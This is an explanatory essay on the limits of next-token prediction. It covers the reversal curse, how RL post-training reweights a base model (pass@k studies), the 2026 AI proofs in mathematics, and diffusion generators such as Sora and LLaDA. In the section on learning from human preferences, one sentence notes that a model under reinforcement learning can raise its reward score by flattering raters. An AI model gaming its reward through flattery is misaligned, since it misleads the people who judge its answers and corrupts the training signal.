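Some models, such as DeepSeek-V3, are trained to predict several tokens at once. These separate predictions can clash. In the earlier example about someone's sister, "an" had a probability of 0.7 and "baker" 0.3, so sampling the two words independently would produce "an baker" 21% of the time. But training on several tokens directly trains the network to prepare for later ones.

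*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reproduced the failure, finding that next-token training did no better than chance when the map was in the prompt. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that GPT-style models can represent a solution, but leaves open whether teacher forcing can ever find it.

It is much less clear how far this extends to ordinary text. The original study didn't test very large models, and its example from fiction, in which a friend betrays the hero and later turns out to have been a double agent, is a conjecture. A model given the betrayal can predict the explanation fairly easily, so it may never learn that a writer has to invent it first. But some models choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it, so next-token training sometimes teaches this kind of preparation.

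### Leaps of thought

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to tasks with many right answers, where a good answer is also a new one. One of its examples is the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever makes up the joke has to think of the punchline before writing the question that leads to it.

In the simplest version of the task, each of several "parents" has many "children", and each training example lists two children and then the parent they share. The model has to produce new examples. It can predict the parent from the two children, which is the Clever Hans cheat again, but it then has to learn which children belong together pair by pair. A parent with 100 children has 100 parent-child links to learn, but about 10,000 ordered pairs of children.

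Each model's score was the share of its outputs that were valid, new and not repeats of one another. Adding training that predicts the whole example at once raised the score of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model nearly fivefold on this task and on a second one, finding three points that are all linked to each other. Models trained only on the next token lost most of their marks by repeating training examples. Diffusion models, which refine all positions together, scored up to five times as high as next-token models of similar size. For small transformers, predicting everything at once helped little or not at all.

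Putting the parent first would make the first task easy. No order helps in the search for three linked points, or in two other tasks the team designed, because every token depends equally on all the others. This makes the criticism harder to answer than the one based on routes. But it's also milder, because next-token training did learn these tasks, though inefficiently, and the researchers expect the gap to shrink with more data. When they tested GPT-2 models on real news, multi-token training made the larger models' summaries only slightly more varied.

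Some of the shortfall came from how the models generated text. The team put a random string before each training example and gave the model a new one for each output. This produced varied, original answers even with greedy decoding and next-token training.

Nagarajan and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning or written reasoning, so their results are weak evidence about the limits of current systems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one shot in May 2026. This is strong evidence against any fixed limit on creative leaps in systems that start from next-token training. But it doesn't show how varied such a model's ideas are over many attempts, which the toy tasks measure.

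### Facts that work in only one direction

The reversal curse may be the most direct consequence of predicting later tokens from earlier ones. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, some with the description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne." On these, the model was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, but only 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. For facts it had learned with the name first, accuracy was 50% in the trained direction and zero in the other.

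For the facts with the name first, the correct name was no more probable than a random name when the model was given the description, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain this result. Adding paraphrases to the training data didn't help, and neither did adding other facts in both orders.

"The Reversal Curse" also reports a similar gap in knowledge about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. This is weaker evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the names appeared in each order in the training data. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid some questions about private individuals, although Llama base models showed the same kind of gap.

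Learning to predict "Uriah Hawthorne" after "Abyssal Melodies" strengthens the association from the title to the name, but doesn't require learning the reverse association. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified transformer, under certain assumptions, that training on facts in one direction gives the right answer to the reversed question no advantage over the wrong ones. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) adds that a fair test needs a relation that can be inverted. "Mary is a doctor" can't be, because it doesn't identify which doctor a question is about.

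Changing the training objective reduces the reversal curse, as we would expect if the objective causes it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, on a reversal test. GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored zero. The two models differ in other ways, but changing Llama's fine-tuning method raised its score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forward and backward, keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained the ordinary way with the same amount of computation.

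These methods may not give a model a single fact that it can use in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that reversal works only if training makes the model predict the answer to the reversed question. The two directions looked like separate entries inside the models studied.

More text alone won't solve the problem for obscure facts. Golovneva and colleagues point out that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and may never appear in the other order. Written reasoning can partly get around this. GPT-4 could already reverse a fact in its prompt, so a model can do the same once it finds the original sentence with a search tool or recalls it while listing possible answers. But this fails if the question gives the model no way to find the fact.

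## What does the training that follows next-token prediction add?

Written reasoning can help a model reverse a fact or decode an unlikely message, and developers train models to use it after pretraining. Kelsey Piper argued that almost all of a chatbot's intelligent behaviour comes from such later stages of training. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent and nearly opposite view, that reinforcement learning mainly makes a base model more likely to do what it could already do. The dispute is partly about what "could" means, and the mathematics of the later stages helps to make that precise.

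### Imitation, preferences and checkable answers

Instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers to prompts, is still next-token prediction. A base model may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. After instruction tuning, an answer is the more likely continuation. Lin points out that this stage changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it is not the removable filter over a neutral model that people often imagine.

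Writing good answers is slow, and people can often recognise a better answer than they could write themselves. Learning from human preferences therefore uses comparisons. The reward model in Ouyang and colleagues' recipe gives each answer a score $R$, and its training fits the scores to the raters' choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

An answer that scores 2 points higher should win about 88% of comparisons. The score is only an estimate of what raters like, so during reinforcement learning a model can also raise its score by flattering them.

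For many reasoning tasks, a program can check the outcome without a rater, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. It can compare a final answer with the known one or run tests on computer code. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned from two rewards that a program could check, one for a correct final answer and one for the right format, according to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026). Neither reward was based on the quality of the reasoning before the answer, yet the model began to check and reconsider its own work.

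### Training on the model's own text

Write $q(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, which is the product of its next-token probabilities. Next-token training lowers $L$, and reinforcement learning raises $J$:

$$L=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{text}}\big[\log q(y\mid x)\big]\qquad\qquad J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The answers in $L$ come from existing text, whereas the model writes the answers in $J$ itself, and $r$ is the reward for the whole answer. $J$ has no correct next token for the model to predict. A proof that nobody has written before can receive full reward if it passes the check.

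The two methods are closer when it comes to changing the parameters. Next-token training moves them in the first of these directions, and a policy gradient, the usual method of reinforcement learning for language models, moves them in the second:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{text}}\Big[\sum_t\nabla\log q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-b\big)\sum_t\nabla\log q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

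Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$, and $b$ is a baseline, typically the average reward. A policy-gradient update is therefore much like next-token training on the model's own answers, except that each answer has a weight. The update makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. Suppose right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and two of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, before rescaling. Every token in a right answer gets the same credit, including tokens in steps that didn't help.

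If all eight answers are wrong, the weights are all zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem has about a 34% chance of getting at least one right answer in eight. With a one-in-a-million chance, it would almost never get a reward. Developers therefore don't start reinforcement learning from a network with random parameters, because it would almost never write a correct proof by chance.

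### What reweighting can and can't do

Developers sometimes subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, $q_0$. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0)$$

where KL measures how different the new probabilities are from the old ones and $\beta$ sets the price of the difference. The best possible solution has a simple form:

$$q^*(y\mid x)=\frac{q_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

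Training multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z$ rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.05 and a reward of 1, every other answer has a reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 0.2. The right answer's multiplier is $e^5$, or about 148, which turns 0.05 into 7.42. The other answers have a multiplier of 1, so their total stays at 0.95. After rescaling, the right answer has a probability of 7.42/8.37, or about 0.89.

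(Direct preference optimisation uses this formula backward. If a reward determines how far a probability should move, then a change in probability implies a reward, so developers can train on the raters' comparisons without a separate reward model.)

The formula allows reinforcement learning to make a very rare answer the usual one. It rules out only answers that start with zero probability, and a softmax gives every token some probability, so every answer has at least a tiny chance. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the multiplier is about 485 million, which raises an answer that the base model would write once in a million attempts to a probability of 99.8%. Calling that "only reweighting" is correct, but most people would call it a new ability. In practice the limit comes from sampling, because training can't reward an answer until the model has produced it.

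The formula also wrongly predicts that the trained model will do at least as well as the base model for any given number of attempts. The formula predicts this because, at the optimum, training never lowers the chance of a right answer on any problem.

### Giving the base model more attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base and RL-trained models by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of solving each problem, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the first solves about 1% and the second solves 50%. With 256 attempts, the first solves about 92% and the second still solves 50%.

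In actual mathematics tests, models with further training solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models solved more when each model was allowed tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On a maths benchmark called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its further-trained version when both had 128 attempts. Tests of programming and of reasoning about images gave similar results, though the starting models in those tests had usually already been instruction-tuned. In one training run, accuracy on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

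Lucky guesses can inflate such scores. Answers in the AIME, an American maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems that each model could still solve. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems from a school maths set and five of six from the AIME. Guessing is also unlikely to produce a program that passes all its tests.

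Yue and colleagues conclude that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning. As further evidence, they found that the base model gave high probabilities to the trained model's answers, though they tested this on only two problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29. Longer training modestly improved reasoning, but learning the expected answer format had a much larger effect.

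Pretraining text is full of problems like these. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), Oh, Zeng and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends to tasks in which a model has to use tools over several turns, such as finding a product in a simulated online shop. They gave 14 base models a simple prompt, interpreted their tool calls leniently, and compared them with the finished versions. The table shows how the largest Gemma 4 model did on the shopping tasks, with 128 attempts at each.

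| Outcome over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeded | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes succeeded | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never succeeded | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Post-training made this model much more consistent, but also more than tripled the share of tasks the model never solved. By three attempts, the base model already matched the post-trained one.

The comparison is a little unfair to the finished models because Oh and colleagues turned off written reasoning in the main tests, and much of the later training teaches models to reason in writing. They also don't know exactly how the companies trained the models, so the loss may not come from reinforcement learning alone.

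Still, the losses are real, and the reweighting formula doesn't predict them. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them, so strengthening one approach can weaken another that a different problem needs. Training also uses only a few sampled answers. Oh and colleagues reduced the loss by raising the sampling temperature on hard problems during training and lowering it on easy ones. This improved both first-attempt accuracy and the number of tasks solved when the model was allowed many attempts, so at least part of the narrowing comes from flaws in current methods.

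Yue and colleagues found that one method, distillation, did extend a model's range. In distillation, a smaller model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. Distillation is ordinary next-token training, so here imitation added more than reinforcement learning did. But it depended on better text, which came from a model that reinforcement learning had helped to produce.

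### Longer training and new combinations

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result. *ProRL* (2025), by researchers at Nvidia, tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on several kinds of problem. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) summarises *ProRL* as arguing that prolonged training can enable a model to solve problems that the base model didn't solve even with extensive sampling.

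Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether rewards can teach a model to combine skills in new ways. They taught a model some invented operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for applying two in a row. For example, if one operation repeats a string and the next adds an "x", "ab" becomes "ababx". The model learned to handle pairs it hadn't seen, and improved on chains of more than two operations, which it had never practised. Next-token training on the same data didn't produce this ability. Because the operations were invented, the model can't have picked up the combinations from the web.

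In chess, researchers can follow a model's individual decisions. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model got a reward only if it found every move of the solution. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it could make the model favor correct moves it had almost never chosen before, but it also made some wrong moves more likely. First-attempt scores rose throughout, while scores with 16 attempts hardly changed in the larger models.

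Two other papers from June 2026 seem to disagree. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model partway through pretraining. Its school maths scores improved whether it had one attempt or 32 at each problem, which the paper describes as expansion. But in the earlier comparisons, base models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to overtake the models trained with reinforcement learning, so 32 may be too few to tell whether that would happen here. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that training made some reasoning patterns more frequent and made the model better at chaining complex steps, but concludes that reinforcement learning refines patterns from pretraining and doesn't create entirely new behaviours.

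Whether chaining counts as a new ability matters a great deal for long tasks. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is about $8\times10^{-31}$, so it would fail in any realistic number of attempts. If training raises the success rate to 99% per step, the chance becomes 37%. The trained model can then write a proof that the base model couldn't, although a critic could fairly say that training only sharpened the base model, which could already do each step. Tests with short problems will tend to miss this kind of gain, because a base model can still complete a short chain by luck.

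The evidence therefore supports Yue and colleagues for short problems of familiar kinds, but not the general claim that a base model sets the limit. It also suggests that pretraining contributes more than Piper says. Shen and colleagues could predict a chess model's score after reinforcement learning from its pretraining loss. When they trained a language model on mathematical text, versions with more pretraining both scored higher and improved faster during reinforcement learning. For their 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share of computing power to use for reinforcement learning grew from 5% to 32% as the total increased. Reinforcement learning seems to help most once pretraining has gone well.

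### What written reasoning and tools add

A transformer performs a fixed number of sequential steps before producing each token. In the largest K2-Horizon model, information passes through 61 layers. If the model first writes 1,000 tokens of working, each one goes back in at the first layer, so the final answer can depend on a chain of up to 61,000 layers. This working plays roughly the role of the physics professor's silent thinking, which the transcript left out. In a message that Marcus quotes in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (May 2026), Cal Newport describes it as a way to approximate memory and flexible computation in an otherwise fixed system.

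The document about prime factors shows how writing out working helps a model, and the limit of that help. To give the factors of 3763 straight away, a model has to find 53 in one pass. If it can write out its working first, it can try 2, 3, 5 and so on, reaching 53 at the sixteenth prime. For a number with hundreds of digits, though, trying primes in order would take longer than anyone could wait.

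Longer reasoning also doesn't necessarily affect the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) cuts a model's reasoning off at different points, measures how much the answer changes, and concludes that rewarding only the final answer isn't enough to make the answer depend on the reasoning. The effects of pretraining can also survive this later training. McCoy and colleagues found that o1 still did better on ciphers whose answers were likely sequences of words.

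Even so, a member of the OpenAI team whose model reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems told Scientific American that extending the model's thinking time from minutes to hours had brought surprising gains.

Tools give a model information from outside itself, which more thinking cannot supply. The model writes a command, and ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. For example, a model might write a program to decode a cipher, read the error message when the program crashes, and correct the faulty line. As Lin says, such a loop can work as a controller that makes decisions, even though each call to the model is still next-token prediction. The loop can also supply the missing circumstances that Corielli worried about, if someone connects the right source.

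Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, lets a model catch errors before they accumulate. A wrong step produces an error message, and the model can try again.

### Playing better than the players in the data

A model trained only to imitate people can surpass them, at least in chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict moves in online games between players below a certain rating. A model that had seen only players rated up to 1,000 played at about 1,500 when the researchers sampled its moves at a low temperature. It used no reinforcement learning or search.

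This happens because weak players make different mistakes. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the right move and 20% choose each of three blunders. A model that samples at a temperature of 1 plays the right move 40% of the time, like the people it learned from. At a temperature of 0.5 this rises to 57%, and near zero it approaches 100%. Sampling at a low temperature is therefore like having the players vote on every move, and few of them could play a whole game that well.

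This fails if most players share the same mistake, because a low temperature then makes the model certain to repeat it. It also can't find a brilliant move that almost nobody would play. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass them, which the researchers attribute to less variety in the data. Next-token training can thus produce a model better than any of its sources, as long as the sources are better together than individually.

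Reinforcement learning has no such limit in principle, because the reward doesn't depend on what people would do. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go only from games against itself, and became stronger than a predecessor that had started by imitating people. Mathematics is similar, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it.

### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

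In autumn 2026, language models proved results that no human text contained. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 8, 2026) settled a question that had been open for about 90 years by proving that, under the standard equations of fluid motion, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The successful group had about 10,000 agents, copies of a model that could run code, read a stored version of the internet and message one another. They took 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI's staff steered the work by moving agents from other problems to this one and passing useful ideas between groups.

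The next results came from a much simpler setup. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and that a solution took about three hours' worth of computation on average. One manuscript lowered the best known exponent for matrix multiplication from about 2.37 to 2.25. The exponent describes how the work grows with the size of the matrices. Another manuscript made progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, and one mathematician thought that progress worth a Fields Medal.

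On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he developed with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* puts its length at 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers.

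These proofs rule out the idea that a language model can only repeat or average what people have written. Some may still come from combining known techniques more patiently than people can. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who studied an earlier OpenAI proof, credited that result to "superhuman levels of patience" and a wide knowledge of technical methods. Claude's part in the Riemann proof is harder to describe as patience. In an account that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then made dozens of contributions that astonished him, including the length of a chain of transformations on which the argument depends. Because this was a collaboration, it is weaker evidence about what Claude could do alone.

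### Which stage gets the credit?

The companies have disclosed far more about how they ran these models than about how they trained them.

| Result | What is public about the training | How the model worked |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold-medal score, July 2025 | General-purpose reasoning model; advances in reinforcement learning | Hours of thinking, no tools |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | In training since August 28; no stages named | About 10,000 agents with code and stored web pages |
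| 722 manuscripts, October 2026 | Unreleased model, presumably the same one | Mostly one prompt per problem |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | An internal version of Claude | Collaboration with a mathematician; proof in Lean |

OpenAI's researchers say their methods are not specific to mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck said this in April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*. The Deep View reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in September it was training the system for "general purpose intelligence". The word "general" doesn't identify a training stage, since both pretraining and reinforcement learning can be general. OpenAI did release a weaker model, for which its *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

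The August 28 date doesn't help much either. OpenAI had a proof eight days later, while training continued, and it switched the agents to a further-trained version during the project. It hasn't said whether that training began from random parameters or from an existing model. It also says it can't rule out that anonymised data from Alpöge's and his collaborator Tristan Buckmaster's use of its products helped improve its models, although the resulting proofs differ from theirs.

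There is some indirect evidence that reinforcement learning makes models more capable. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up began roughly when reasoning models appeared and laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI adds that the clearest speed-ups are in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. Training on checkable answers should help most in those fields. But models also became larger and got more time to think over the same period, and automatic checking helps models while they are working as well as during training.

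Small improvements at each step of a long proof should add up to a large difference, so it would be surprising if reinforcement learning had contributed little. It would be just as surprising if these models could have managed without pretraining, which first exposes a model to most of the mathematics it later uses. To measure how much each contributed, a laboratory would have to give the base version of one of these models the same tools, checker and number of tokens, and see how many of the problems it solved. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published that comparison.

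## Are Sora and other generators next-pixel predictors?

OpenAI's video generator Sora did not predict the next pixel. The company's report *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) describes it as a diffusion model, which learns to recover clean data from data mixed with noise. Sora worked on all parts of a clip together instead of one after another. Some image and video generators do work in sequence, though, and some language models don't, so comparing them helps show how much depends on predicting the *next* item.

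### How Sora turned noise into video

A minute of video at 1920×1080 pixels and 30 frames per second contains about 3.7 billion pixels, so predicting them one at a time would take 3.7 billion steps. Sora used a different process:

1. **Compression.** A separate network shrinks the video in both space and time, producing a smaller grid of numbers. Sora trained on these compressed grids and not on pixels.
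2. **Spacetime patches.** Software cuts the grid into patches, each covering a small area of the picture for a short time. The transformer processes patches as a language model processes tokens, but a patch holds continuous numbers, whereas a token comes from a fixed list. An image is simply a video with one frame.
3. **Noise.** During training, software mixes the patches with random numbers.
4. **Denoising.** The transformer receives the noisy patches and a text description of the video, and predicts the clean patches.
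5. **Decoding.** Another network converts finished patches back into pixels.

Sora made a video by starting with a grid of pure noise and removing the noise step by step, guided by the prompt. A GPT model first expanded the user's short prompt into a long caption, because Sora had trained on detailed captions that another model wrote.

The arithmetic is simple for a single number in a patch. If $x_0$ is the clean value and $\varepsilon$ the noise, the noisy value is

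$$x=\alpha x_0+\sigma\varepsilon$$

where the weights $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ set the amount of noise. With a clean value of 2.0, noise of −1.0 and weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the noisy value is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0. The network receives the 1.0, along with the other noisy values and the prompt. Suppose it estimates the noise at −0.9. Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the clean value:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{1.0-0.6\times(-0.9)}{0.8}=1.925$$

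A network can also estimate the clean value directly, since either estimate determines the other. Training typically reduces the squared error of the estimate.

One step isn't enough when there is a lot of noise. If the clean value is equally likely to be 2 or −2 and the noise hides which, the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is 0, and a video made of such averages would be blurry. Generators therefore remove only some of the noise at each step. One common method mixes the two estimates again with less noise. In the example, weights of 0.96 and 0.28 give a new value of about 1.6. The network then runs again on the cleaner patches.

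Sora could also extend a video backward in time. OpenAI published three clips that begin differently but have the same ending. A model trained only to predict later frames from earlier ones would have no direct way to do this.

It is fair to call Sora a predictor, because it was trained to predict clean patches, but "next" and "pixel" are both wrong. Other leading generators worked similarly. Google's *Gemini Diffusion* (2025) introduced a text model that turns noise into words, and compared the method to how the company's best image and video models worked at the time. The training method doesn't settle whether Sora learned any physics.

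### Generators that do work in sequence

OpenAI had built a true next-pixel predictor four years earlier. *Generative Pretraining From Pixels* (Chen, Radford and colleagues, 2020) describes Image GPT, a GPT-2-sized transformer trained to predict the pixels of small images in sequence. Its design did not encode the two-dimensional layout of images. In an image 32 pixels wide, the pixel directly above the current one comes 32 positions earlier in the sequence, and the model had to learn that the two are neighbours.

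Image GPT was trained to predict the next pixel in unlabelled images. A linear probe on its activations could sort small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and lorries, with 96.3% accuracy. Chen and colleagues report that this beat a conventional image network trained on correctly labelled images. Next-pixel prediction had produced activations that carried information about objects, much as predicting the characters of Amazon reviews had produced a neuron that tracked the reviewer's opinion.

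Learning to predict pixels takes a lot of data, however. In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained next-pixel models of various sizes, including one with 449 million parameters, to measure how they improve with scale. To make the best use of computing power, the models needed more than 400 pixels of training data per parameter, compared with about 20 tokens per parameter for language models. A pixel carries much less information than a word like "cat", since an orange pixel could belong to a cat, a car or a sunset.

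The improvement was regular enough to predict. The researchers used results from smaller models to predict that a larger one would classify 46.39% of images correctly in a standard test with 1,000 categories, and it scored 46.41%. They project a score of about 85% for an 81-billion-parameter model trained with $10^{24}$ operations, and expect this to become feasible within five years. But that is nearly 3,000 times as much computation as their largest run used, and they tested only images of up to 64×64 pixels. Other training methods already reach similar accuracy with less than 1/2,000 of that computation.

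Most sequential generators therefore compress images first. One network divides an image into regions and replaces each with a token, which is the number of the closest entry in a learned codebook. A transformer predicts the tokens in order, and a decoder turns them back into pixels. If each token stands for a 16×16-pixel square, a 256×256 image needs 256 predictions instead of 65,536. Google's video model VideoPoet and some versions of Nvidia's Cosmos work this way. They are next-token predictors in the same sense as GPT, except that their tokens stand for pieces of video.

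Interactive systems work in sequence for a different reason. The survey *World Models* gives DeepMind's Genie as an example of a model that generates environments a user can act in. Such a system can't finish a whole clip in advance, because what happens next depends on what the user does. It has to predict

$$p(o_{t+1}\mid o_1,\dots,o_t,\;a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

where $o$ stands for a frame and $a$ for an action. "Next-frame predictor" is a good description of this. The system may still use diffusion to produce each frame, so a generator can work in sequence from one frame to the next without doing so within a frame.

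| Generator | What it predicts | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Image GPT | The next pixel | Row by row |
| VideoPoet | The next visual token | Token by token |
| Interactive systems | The next frame, given the user's actions | Frame by frame |
| Sora | Clean versions of all the noisy patches | All together, in repeated steps |

### Language models that fill in blanks

Diffusion is harder to apply to text because you can't add a little noise to a word the way you can to a brightness value. Early text diffusion models instead added noise to the vectors that represent words. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), their output often drifted far from the vector of any real word, and rounding to the nearest word then gave incoherent text. Most researchers switched to hiding or replacing whole tokens, but the vector approach is now making a comeback, according to Dieleman's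 *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026).

The best-known example is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained from scratch. For each training text, they picked a masking rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1, hid each token with probability $t$, and had a transformer predict all the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. The loss is

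$$L=-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}}\log q(x_i\mid\text{visible tokens})\right]$$

A masking rate of one third might hide "cat" and "mat" in "The cat sat on the mat". If the model gives "cat" a probability of 1/4 and "mat" 1/2, the losses are 2 bits and 1 bit. Only a third of the tokens are hidden, so multiplying the total by 3 gives 9 bits, an estimate of the loss for all six. BERT also learned by filling in blanks, but it always had to predict the same share of tokens. LLaDA has to predict anywhere from almost none to almost all of them, so it also learns to generate text when very little is given.

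To answer a question, LLaDA starts with a row of blanks and predicts all of them at once. It keeps the predictions it assigned the highest probability, blanks out the rest, and predicts those again. If it filled in an eight-token answer in four equal steps, it would keep two new tokens at each step.

Google's models corrupt text differently. DiffusionGemma, which was converted from Gemma 4, starts with a block of 256 random tokens and replaces them over about 12 passes on average. In the report's simplified illustration, "blue moon" becomes "dark cloud" and then "red sunset". Because any token might be noise, the model can change a word it has already written. It adds each finished block to the text before starting the next, so it writes the blocks from left to right, but not the tokens within each block.

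As in multi-token prediction, choosing several tokens at once can produce clashes such as "an baker". The DiffusionGemma report describes ways to reduce this problem. A model can avoid such clashes by revealing one token at a time, but then it loses the speed that makes diffusion attractive.

### Next-token prediction in every order

Masked diffusion is closer to next-token prediction than it looks. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that the kind of loss LLaDA uses equals the ordinary next-token loss averaged over every possible order of the tokens. A six-token sentence has 720 possible orders, one of which is left to right.

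The chain rule of probability works in all 720 orders. In the example about the sister's job, the probability of "an accountant" was 0.5. From left to right, this is 0.7 for "an" times 0.5/0.7 for "accountant". If the noun comes first, it is 0.5 for "accountant" times 1 for "an". The result is the same, but the second calculation is easier because the model doesn't have to anticipate a noun when it chooses the article.

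The order can matter far more than this, as it did for the document about prime factors. A model that learns every order has to learn the hard ones as well as the easy ones.

### Can diffusion models do the same things?

LLaDA could learn a task from examples in its prompt and, after instruction tuning, hold a conversation over several turns. Before instruction tuning, it performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B. It scored 65.9 to Llama's 65.4 on the exam benchmark MMLU and 70.7 to 53.1 on school maths problems, but scored lower on several tests of common sense. The models were trained on different texts, with 15 trillion tokens for Llama and 2.3 trillion for LLaDA, so we can't tell from this comparison which method is better.

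*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor, iLLaDA, trained on 12 trillion tokens. The table compares it with Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model of about the same size trained on 18 trillion.

| Test | iLLaDA, base | Qwen2.5, base | iLLaDA, instruction-tuned | Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8 | 71.9 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
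| GSM8K (school maths) | 81.9 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 91.6 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 38.4 | 41.1 | 56.7 | 75.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 50.0 | 56.7 | 65.9 | 84.8 |
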